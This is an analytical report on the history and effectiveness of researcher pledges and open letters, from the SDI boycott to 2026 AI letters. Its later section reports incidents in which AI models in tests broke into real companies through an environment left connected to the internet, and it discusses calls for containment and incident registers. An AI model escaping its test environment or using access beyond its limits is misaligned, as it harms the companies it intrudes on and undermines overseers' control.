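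Few other campaigns have reported their support as usefully as the missile-defence pledge, which gave the share of signatories in elite physics departments as well as a total of 6,500. The total alone doesn't show whether nearly everyone signed or hardly anyone did. The share also shows how many people in the group did not sign, which was 43%. The remaining weakness is the choice of group, since most missile-defence work happened outside elite physics departments.

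The signers of the SDI boycott did not speak for physicists on every point. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Many physicists who agreed with the signers about the programme therefore still wanted the research done. Jack Ruina, who was also deeply concerned about SDI's goals, objected to the boycott for a different reason. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues.

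Signing carried some risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told a Senate committee that he was not interested in giving research money to outspoken critics of the department's aims, "even for basic research". But a professor could refuse SDI money and still apply elsewhere, including to other military programmes. Staff at government and industrial laboratories usually had little control over their funding sources, and Physics Today noted that for some of them the pledge might amount to a promise to resign. Laboratory staff instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, without promising anything about their own work.

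The SDI office responded immediately. Ionson said that the pledge would have no impact "whatsoever" and that most signers worked in irrelevant disciplines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. A spokesman added that scientists had submitted 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals in early 1986, and that the office could afford to fund only a tenth of them. Both men had reason to play down the boycott, but by these figures it was hard to leave the programme short of researchers. Even if the boycott had halved the number of proposals, there would still have been five for every grant. The boycott may have lowered the average quality of proposals, but nobody seems to have measured this.

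The organisers had more hope of influencing Congress, which did cut SDI. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that for fiscal 1987, the first budget after the pledge reached its full size, the administration requested $4.8 billion and got $3.5 billion. That is a cut of 27%. But GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a review by Congress's auditors, found that SDI received on average 29% less than requested between 1985 and 1993, and at least 20% less in every year. This includes 1985, whose budget Congress settled before the pledge existed. If the pledge had a large effect, it should have appeared in the 1987 budget, but that year's cut was similar to the others.

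Auditors put the programme's spending at $30.4 billion by 1993. That May the defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced the end of the Star Wars era and shifted the work to defence against shorter-range missiles. He said the dispute "wasn't decided on the merits" and that the collapse of the Soviet Union had sealed the programme's fate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Era Ends as Aspin Changes Focus*. The signers had been right about the shield, which nobody built, but they can't take much credit for stopping it. Kogut's claim that the campaign convinced many members of Congress may still be true, but critical technical studies were reaching them at the same time, and Scribner gives those studies more weight.

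### A pledge against autonomous weapons

AI researchers made a similar promise in the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which the Future of Life Institute announced at a large AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July. Signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had already signed when the pledge was announced. Signers included Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. By April 2026 the pledge's signature counter had reached 5,218.

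Tegmark welcomed the pledge as a shift "from talk to action", and for a few signers it was. Most, including University College London and two AI societies, did not make weapons, so they could keep the promise without changing what they did. The press release names no large arms manufacturer among the signatories.

The pledge was also hard to apply. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Conn's (2018) announcement for FLI, defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, target and kill a person with nobody making the final decision. That excludes drones under human control and systems that only shoot down other weapons. An engineer could therefore write software that finds people in drone footage if a soldier approves each strike. If the army later removes the approval step, her code will become part of an autonomous weapon without her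 doing anything new. The signers also promised not to "support" such weapons, but it is unclear whether that covers her.

The signers also wanted governments to create international law. Conn counted 26 countries in favour of some kind of ban, and the pledge page later listed 30. UN talks went on for years but had not produced a treaty by the end of 2025. Nobody has published a check on whether the signers kept their word, and checking would be difficult because the relevant contracts are often secret.

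### One university and one company

The two other cases from 2018 had single, named targets, and both got answers quickly.

The KAIST boycott was a response to a military AI centre that the university had opened only that February with Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who also helped to organise the Stockholm pledge, led the boycott. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Because they asked only for an assurance, the university could easily end the dispute. The president denied any such intention almost at once, and the signers called off the boycott within a week.

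The promise seems to have held, in that no breach is publicly known. But the centre stayed open, and its declared subjects included decision systems for commanders and object recognition and tracking, which a designer of autonomous weapons would need. The boycotters had no right to inspect the centre, so they had to trust the president's word. Their best protection was probably that KAIST depends on foreign collaborators and would not want a second boycott.

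Google employees who protested against Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". The signers did not promise to refuse any work themselves, though about a dozen employees resigned over the project.

Google responded two months after the letter became public, and met the first request more fully than the second. It let the contract run until it expired in 2019. Its new AI principles ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, but the company said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

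Losing Google inconvenienced the Pentagon, but other contractors, notably Palantir, continued working on Maven, which grew into a much larger system. The signers therefore changed who did the work and perhaps delayed it.

Google returned to military work in stages. It shared a large Pentagon cloud contract from 2022, and in February 2025, a little under seven years after publishing its AI principles, it deleted their passage on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis, who had signed the Stockholm pledge, wrote the post presenting the new version with one co-author. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. He did not necessarily break his pledge, because a company can help a democratic army without building weapons that choose their own victims. Still, a company can rewrite its principles whenever its interests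 change, and in 2026 some Google staff were again signing letters about military AI.

### Biologists draw new lines

Two recent efforts in biology are closer to Berg's letter, because the people proposing limits again knew how to do the work.

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a list of shared commitments. They included Frances Arnold, already a Nobel laureate, and David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design later that year. AI can help design useful enzymes and vaccines, but it might also help design toxins. Some of the commitments, such as avoiding research likely to cause overall harm, are too vague to test. A much more definite one is to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

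DNA synthesis is a good point for a safety check because a designed protein is only a computer file until somebody makes the DNA that tells a cell how to build it. Screening the DNA can stop a dangerous design before the protein is made. The promise is also easy to keep, since many large suppliers already screened. Someone planning an attack would not sign, and could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The commitment can work against such a person only indirectly, if scientists take enough business away from these suppliers to make them start screening.

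A similar US rule for federally funded laboratories followed within two months. The government had ordered its preparation in October 2023, so the signers may not deserve credit for it.

The second effort was "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a warning that 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. The scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

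"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) recommended that nobody try to create a mirror cell, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells, unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. It also recommended that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. The paper is more a warning than a pledge, but she gave up research of her own, as did the eleven scientists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

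The authors thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. That made it a good time to ask researchers not to create one, because no company had a product to lose and no laboratory was close to succeeding. It also means that the absence of mirror bacteria today isn't evidence that the warning worked. Researchers can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

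### When self-restraint holds

Four features help explain why some of these promises worked better than others. A few people must control the work, or outsiders will take it over. The signers need a clear line, so that they agree about what they have given up. Others must be able to notice a breach. The signers also need an alternative that doesn't require them to sacrifice too much. The table assesses each case on these features, along with a promise by engineers to stop making the most advanced AI models more capable.

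| Promise or demand | Few actors | Clear line | Visible breaches | Cheap alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Mostly, when scientists published | Yes, other experiments for some months |
| SDI money, 1985 | No | Yes | Mostly, through grants | For professors, but not laboratory staff |
| Autonomous weapons, 2018 | No | Partly | Rarely | Yes, for most signers |
| KAIST, 2018 | Yes, one university | Partly | Rarely | Yes |
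| Project Maven, 2018 | No, rivals could replace Google | Yes for the contract, no for "warfare technology" | To some employees | Yes, for Google at the time |
| Protein design, 2024 | No | Yes for DNA orders, no for general harm | Partly, through suppliers' records | Yes |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Probably, over years of preparation | Yes, mirror molecules |
| More capable AI models | A few companies, but thousands of engineers | No | Rarely from outside | No |

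The most promising feature of AI for such pledges seems to be that few companies can train a leading model. But even in a small group, a pledge can fail if one member refuses. In 1939 a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Time describes this as the last such attempt at self-policing before Berg's. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt soon broke down. A frontier lab that stopped alone would be in a similar position, since its rivals could catch up while it waited.

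Drawing a line between permitted and forbidden work is harder still. A biologist reading Berg's letter could usually tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. Suppose an AI engineer has promised to do only safety research, and works on getting a model to follow instructions more reliably. This makes the model less likely to do something its user didn't want, but it also makes it a better product and perhaps a better tool for building the next model. Two honest signers could disagree about whether she had broken her promise. A limit on the computing power used for training would be clearer, but somebody would have to lower it from time to time, because engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

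Academic biologists also had to publish to get credit for an experiment, and publishing would have exposed a breach. Frontier AI labs, by contrast, keep much of their best work secret. Outsiders can see a data centre from the air but cannot tell what the lab is training there. Colleagues are much more able to notice a breach, but they may lose their jobs if they report it.

Perhaps the greatest difference is how much those who stop could lose. Berg and his colleagues kept their salaries and laboratories during the pause, and no customer left them for a competitor. An AI company that stops improving its models could lose customers and investors, and then its staff. AI development also gets its money from many investors and customers, so no single funder could enforce the rules by withholding money, as the NIH could.

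A narrower promise might still work. In October 2026, 463 experts requested an agreement not to connect models with hacking abilities to the internet, which is closer to Berg's list of experiments than a promise to stop making AI more capable would be. It would pass two of the four tests reasonably well, because a model is either connected or not, and the company could keep developing it offline. However, outsiders would still struggle to detect breaches, and the companies would lose some sales.

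The biologists who signed the 1974 letter controlled their own laboratories, so their signatures were enough to stop the experiments there. An engineer at a frontier lab has no such control over her project, so her promise alone cannot stop it, a weakness the laboratory physicists of 1986 had already found. The walkout proposed in May 2026 would therefore begin only after enough engineers had agreed.

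## Public warnings and calls to halt development

Most people who worry about AI don't work at a frontier lab, so they can't put pressure on one by refusing to work. Since 2023, tens of thousands of them have instead signed open letters asking companies and governments to act. Some of these letters call for a halt to AI development, while others only warn of its risks.

### Six months without a bigger model

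In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days later, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, under independent oversight, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

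In the letter, which runs to about 600 words, the signers also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. They cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and answered, "That point is now."

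FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signers, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. People who got hold of the letter before its launch had maliciously added a few false names. The signature counter later reached 31,810.

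The letter cited a dozen pieces of research, and four of the researchers soon objected, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued that AI could already worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. She said AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do that.

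Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that citing people only means "we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This is a fair account of how citations work, but it is a weak defence here because Bender disputed the sentence itself. It was about the risks of AI "with human-competitive intelligence", and Bender denied that such AI existed or that anyone was making it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose work the letter also cited, stood by the letter.

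No lab paused development after the letter. Google announced in May that Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, was still in training. The same month, Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He disagreed with the letter's approach and did not cite it as the reason. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter did not affect the industry's pace.

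FLI believed the labs would have liked to pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop. If so, an open letter was a poor tool, because it gave a lab no way to promise to pause if its rivals did too.

### Twenty-two words

CAIS took the opposite approach two months later. On 30 May 2023, it published a single sentence of 22 words calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long. In it, CAIS explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might overcome this. AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* quotes a further aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern.

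The sentence gives no probability or date. It doesn't specify whether the danger comes from people misusing AI or from a system that nobody can control, and it proposes no remedy. Both supporters of a moratorium and people building the next model could sign it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signers. They ran the three leading labs and had not signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, one of the scientists behind GPT, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, researchers on pandemics and climate change, and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. CAIS confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, so it avoided FLI's trouble with false names.

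The statement's brevity drew in the heads of AI labs and also left them free to continue their work. Altman could agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority and then return to developing a larger model without contradicting the statement.

### Washington and London in 2023

Governments did a lot about AI in the rest of 2023, but the dates show that the two texts did not prompt all of it.

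The British government announced a taskforce on large AI models in mid-March, before the pause letter, so neither text can have caused that decision. It gave the taskforce £100 million in April. Ministers first presented the taskforce largely as a way to build up British AI, but worry about extreme risks probably changed its job. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities.

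Altman's Senate hearing took place on 16 May, two weeks before the CAIS statement. Senators asked about the pause letter, and one witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed it. But tens of millions of people were already using ChatGPT, so Congress would almost certainly have wanted to question OpenAI even without the letter.

The CAIS statement may have influenced the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the evidence is unusually direct for an open letter. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech the week before delegates met in November. But eight days is very little time to conceive a summit, and Sunak had already discussed extreme risks with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. More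 likely, he used the statement to make a respectable case for a plan he was already considering.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. They did not mention extinction or a pause. The US announced its own safety institute that week.

FLI made modest claims for its letter. In the week of its release, a nonprofit asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, which the commission never did. That same week, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, urged governments to apply its ethical principles for AI. FLI says UNESCO used the letter to press its member states. This is plausible, but UNESCO had adopted those principles in 2021, so at most the letter gave it a good occasion to restate its position.

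Both texts probably had more effect on what officials felt able to say. The forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* lists this as a goal. A co-signer who speaks to officials and business leaders writes there that nearly every talk includes a slide with the sentence and selected names. This is a supporter's testimony, but the mechanism is plausible, because an official who will never read a technical argument can take in one sentence and a dozen names.

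### Who gains from a warning

Critics of both texts asked whether the signers were protecting their companies. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. His foundation was also a major donor to FLI. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and called the accusation "quite hilarious".

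The CAIS statement raised the opposite suspicion, that signers who already led the field wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Safety rules cost money, and a large company can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. Two weeks earlier, Altman had suggested to the Senate that the government license the most capable models. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) also raised the question in its headline of whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful.

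This suspicion has lasted. In August 2026, AI companies signed a letter about cyber-defence, and most of the vendors that signed already sold AI security products. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE compared a developer that ships more capable models while warning of disaster to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers".

The CAIS statement did not ask for a licence or any other rule, and many of its signers had no AI company to protect. OpenAI's later conduct also fits poorly with the accusation that AI companies wanted rules to keep rivals out. In 2024 it opposed a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It seems instead to have wanted a reputation for responsibility without the duties.

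The signatories' motives don't make the warning false. A reader who discounts Altman's signature because of his self-interest can still give full weight to Hinton's, since Hinton had just resigned from Google to speak freely.

### Extinction and present harms

The cited researchers also complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender lists concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the natural environment and to the information people rely on. The philosopher Émile Torres objected that the letter ignored what AI companies had already done, such as having Kenyan contractors review content for ChatGPT at poverty-level wages. Torres blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who might live in the far future.

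FLI answered that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and listed its support for European AI legislation and for US action against misleading claims about AI. Hendrycks also called for work on present harms when he released the CAIS statement.

The organisers' replies show that they cared about both present harms and extinction, but the critics worried that attention is limited. A minister who spends their one hour for AI on extinction has no time left for wages or discrimination. This criticism applies less to the pause letter than to the CAIS statement, which mentions no AI risk except extinction. The letter's signers also raised propaganda and job losses, and they requested audits and liability, which many of the critics wanted too. Experiments could test whether such warnings reduce people's concern about present harms, but in 2023 both sides argued about this without experimental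 evidence.

The objection changed after AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026. Three Spanish experts quoted in Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* called apocalyptic talk a smokescreen and said the law should treat the hacks as cybercrimes and hold the developers liable. Carmela Troncoso, who directs research at a Max Planck institute for security and privacy, said in El Español's *Carmela Troncoso, la española que pide límites en el desarrollo* (2026) that stories of AI "escaping" take the blame off the companies that let it out.

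This argument is better than the one from 2023 because it includes an explanation of how the distraction works. Describing an incident as a machine's rebellion makes the company look like a victim, even if an engineer left a test environment connected to the internet, in which case the company was careless and may owe damages.

### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

Mitchell also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Governments later adopted this kind of measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. Both rules imposed duties on developers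 without requiring them to stop, but they show that a threshold could be specified.

In March 2023, nobody outside OpenAI could have determined how much computation the letter's GPT-4 threshold represented, because the company had not published the figure. The letter also did not specify who would inspect the data centres. FLI thought that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that only a very small group of developers would have to stop. The group's size would have made a pause easier to monitor, but each developer had a strong reason to continue.

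FLI cited the biologists' pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s as a precedent. The comparison is weak because most signers of the pause letter could not have trained a model larger than GPT-4, so they had no such work of their own to pause. The AI pause could in principle have been enforced with a published threshold and government inspectors, but the six months would have ended before anyone could arrange them.

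### A ban with two conditions

For its next big campaign, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) borrowed the short format of the CAIS statement. FLI's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. Its preamble also states the aim of creating common knowledge, in this case of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

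The list was much more politically varied than the earlier ones. The launch announcement now on FLI's site, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. It also names a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. CAIS called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and counted over 50,000 of them within weeks. A later count on the statement's own site was 71,390, and another FLI page gives 134,015.

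Most of these signatories have no expertise in AI. They were included because a senator will find it harder to ignore a coalition with supporters of both parties than a computer scientist. For the same reason, FLI released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation. It presumably includes people who were undecided or wanted something much milder than a ban.

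The text is less definite than the word "prohibition" suggests. Russell, who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Nobody has said who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or whether a poll would be enough to show public buy-in. The preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the launch announcement uses "most", and a ban based on that definition would apply earlier.

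No government is known to have adopted the ban, and frontier labs continued to build more capable models through 2026. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the CAIS statement, had not signed the call for a ban when it launched.

### Keeping models with hacking abilities offline

The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 has a narrower subject. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said he and his colleagues drafted it after talking with people in AI and computer security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They were responding to a run of failed tests. Anthropic, for example, had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models broke into real companies because a partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to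 the internet (InfoCom, 2026, *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*).

The signers made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, test or deploy models with hacking abilities should contain them securely, and disconnect them from the internet by default at first.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models outside access.
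- Developers should report every security incident involving a containment failure to that body, which would keep a register and eventually make the incidents public.

The number of signers rose from more than 200 in the first report, NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, to 499 six days later. The signers include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Troncoso and Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. The security specialists among them bring experience of how isolated systems fail, which earlier lists mostly lacked.

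LeCun, who did not sign the letter, blamed engineering mistakes, a view close to that of the signers. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Signers could want the same containment whether they believed that the models were dangerous, that the companies were careless, or both.

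Infobae points out that the letter gives no details about who would lead or fund the new body, or how companies would be forced to report. The signers considered voluntary commitments insufficient, and the month before, six large technology companies had signed a White House accord with no enforcement mechanism. The Trump administration opposed binding rules, so it was unlikely to provide enforcement.

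News reports mentioned several official moves alongside the letter, but all of them came before it. Canada's AI minister had suggested an international "technology stability board" by 30 September. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the previous Friday that existing European law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Two days before the letter, the US had lifted its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) early access to models. No government is known to have set up the proposed body or register since the letter. Two months is a short time to set up an international institution, though companies could have disconnected their models within days.

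### A campaign against one company's reputation

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a 69-word statement. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

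Outsiders can investigate two of the specific charges. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures. CAIS also alleges that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The overall verdict is harder to test. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. The statement also doesn't address whether any rival is safer, which an engineer choosing an employer would want to know. Exame also describes a safeguard that the signers omit, an independent trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board even after the share sale.

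About 80 people signed, including some who had spent years opposing each other. They include leaders of the protest group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, as well as Torres, who had attacked the pause letter, and Tegmark, whose institute wrote it. Among the others are the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, and three winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics. They could agree because the text criticises Anthropic without proposing what to do about AI. An accelerationist may sign because he thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to get favourable rules, while a PauseAI organiser may sign because she thinks the company is creating the danger.

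An organisation that had faced the self-interest objection now raises it in a text of its own. In 2023 Hendrycks welcomed Amodei's signature, and in 2026 he led a campaign that accused Amodei's company, Anthropic, of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Igor Babuschkin, who is on the new list, also has an interest in the matter, since he co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company.

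Tegmark urged people to think twice before investing, according to The National, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The initial price range was $70 to $78 a share, according to ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026), and The National reported an expected price of $83. The sale went ahead, and Mint put the proceeds at $81.3 billion and the company's value at about $1.5 trillion.

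The price suggests that the statement did little to reduce demand, but this was a weak test. Most large investors had probably placed their orders before the statement appeared. Anthropic had also devoted a third of its listing document to the risks of AI, according to El Español, so investors could already have read most of what the signers told them about the danger. An effect on recruitment would take longer to appear and could matter more, because the company competes for engineers who care about safety.

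### Length and precision

A long letter gives readers more to disagree with. If a letter makes ten requests and 90% of readers accept each one, independently of the others, only 35% would accept all ten. In practice, some people sign without agreeing to everything, and FLI conceded that this was true of its pause letter. A signature on such a letter therefore doesn't show which parts the signer supports. The 22-word "Statement on AI Risk" leaves much less doubt about what its signers endorsed.

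A short statement can still be precise. The Statement on Superintelligence is nearly as short as the CAIS statement, but it is a call for something far more drastic.

| Text | Length | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | No training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Unclear, since it doesn't say what a global priority involves |
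| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | A ban that lasts until both conditions are met |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Three recommendations | Disconnected models, an international body and a public register |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | 69 words | Unclear, perhaps fewer investors or a restored promise to pause |

People who would have to comply with a precise request tend not to sign it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement that required nothing of their companies, but not the two texts that called for a halt. Organisers who want powerful signatories will therefore probably have to accept vaguer wording. That may be worthwhile when few officials have heard of a risk, as in early 2023, but it is much less so once prime ministers are quoting the warning in speeches.

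Of the five texts, only the October 2026 letter makes a precise request that one company could meet alone without giving up its competitive position, which is to disconnect its own models. No single lab could ban superintelligence or found an international body.

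## Letters by employees of AI companies

Most people who sign public warnings can only ask a frontier lab to change course, but its employees can also threaten to leave. Nearly everyone at OpenAI made that threat in November 2023.

### Seven hundred people against a board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. In a letter circulating by Monday, employees told the directors they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, who had quit in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to remove Altman as a member of the board.

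OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday, November 21, 2023. The staff's letter had also demanded that all four directors resign, and one kept his seat, but the staff quickly got most of what they had asked for.

The OpenAI staff letter was an unusual conditional pledge because it depended on the board's answer instead of the number of signers. Signing carried little risk, since Microsoft had offered the staff jobs and nobody stood out on a list that included nine in ten colleagues. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman. The staff did not win on their own, because Microsoft and other investors were also pressing the board to bring him back. But the staff's threat to leave made that pressure very hard to resist, since OpenAI would have been worth little without its researchers.

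They did not win a safety measure either. The outcome may even have weakened one, since OpenAI's nonprofit board existed partly to overrule the business if its mission required that, and the directors found they could not do so against the wishes of both employees and investors. A commenter on Zvi's post about *Pacing the Frontier* argues that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and cites this one as the example. That may be right, but investors would probably oppose a demand to slow down, which would make it much harder to win.

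### The right to warn

The next well-known letter by AI staff, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", appeared on 4 June 2024 and had only thirteen signers. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

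The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking any law. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

- not to stop staff from criticising the company over risks, or take away money they have already earned if they do,
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body,
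- to allow open discussion of risks as long as people protect trade secrets, and
- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first request arose from a Vox report in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, had refused. Within days of the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the promise. This was before the letter came out, so the credit belongs to the reporters and their sources. OpenAI responded to the second request by saying it already had an anonymous hotline.

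The law changed more slowly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This partly meets the second request. But the law mainly protects staff whose job is to deal with such risks, and it lacks the protection for going to the press that the fourth request sought. William Saunders, another signer, argued for stronger protection before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Senators introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress is not known to have passed it.

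Google DeepMind's limits on what staff may say in public were still in dispute in October 2026. Despite restrictions in her employment contract, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC why she was resigning, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes her saying that people were "scared of retaliation". Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Such channels meet part of the second request from 2024, but they don't allow staff to criticise the company publicly, as the first request sought.

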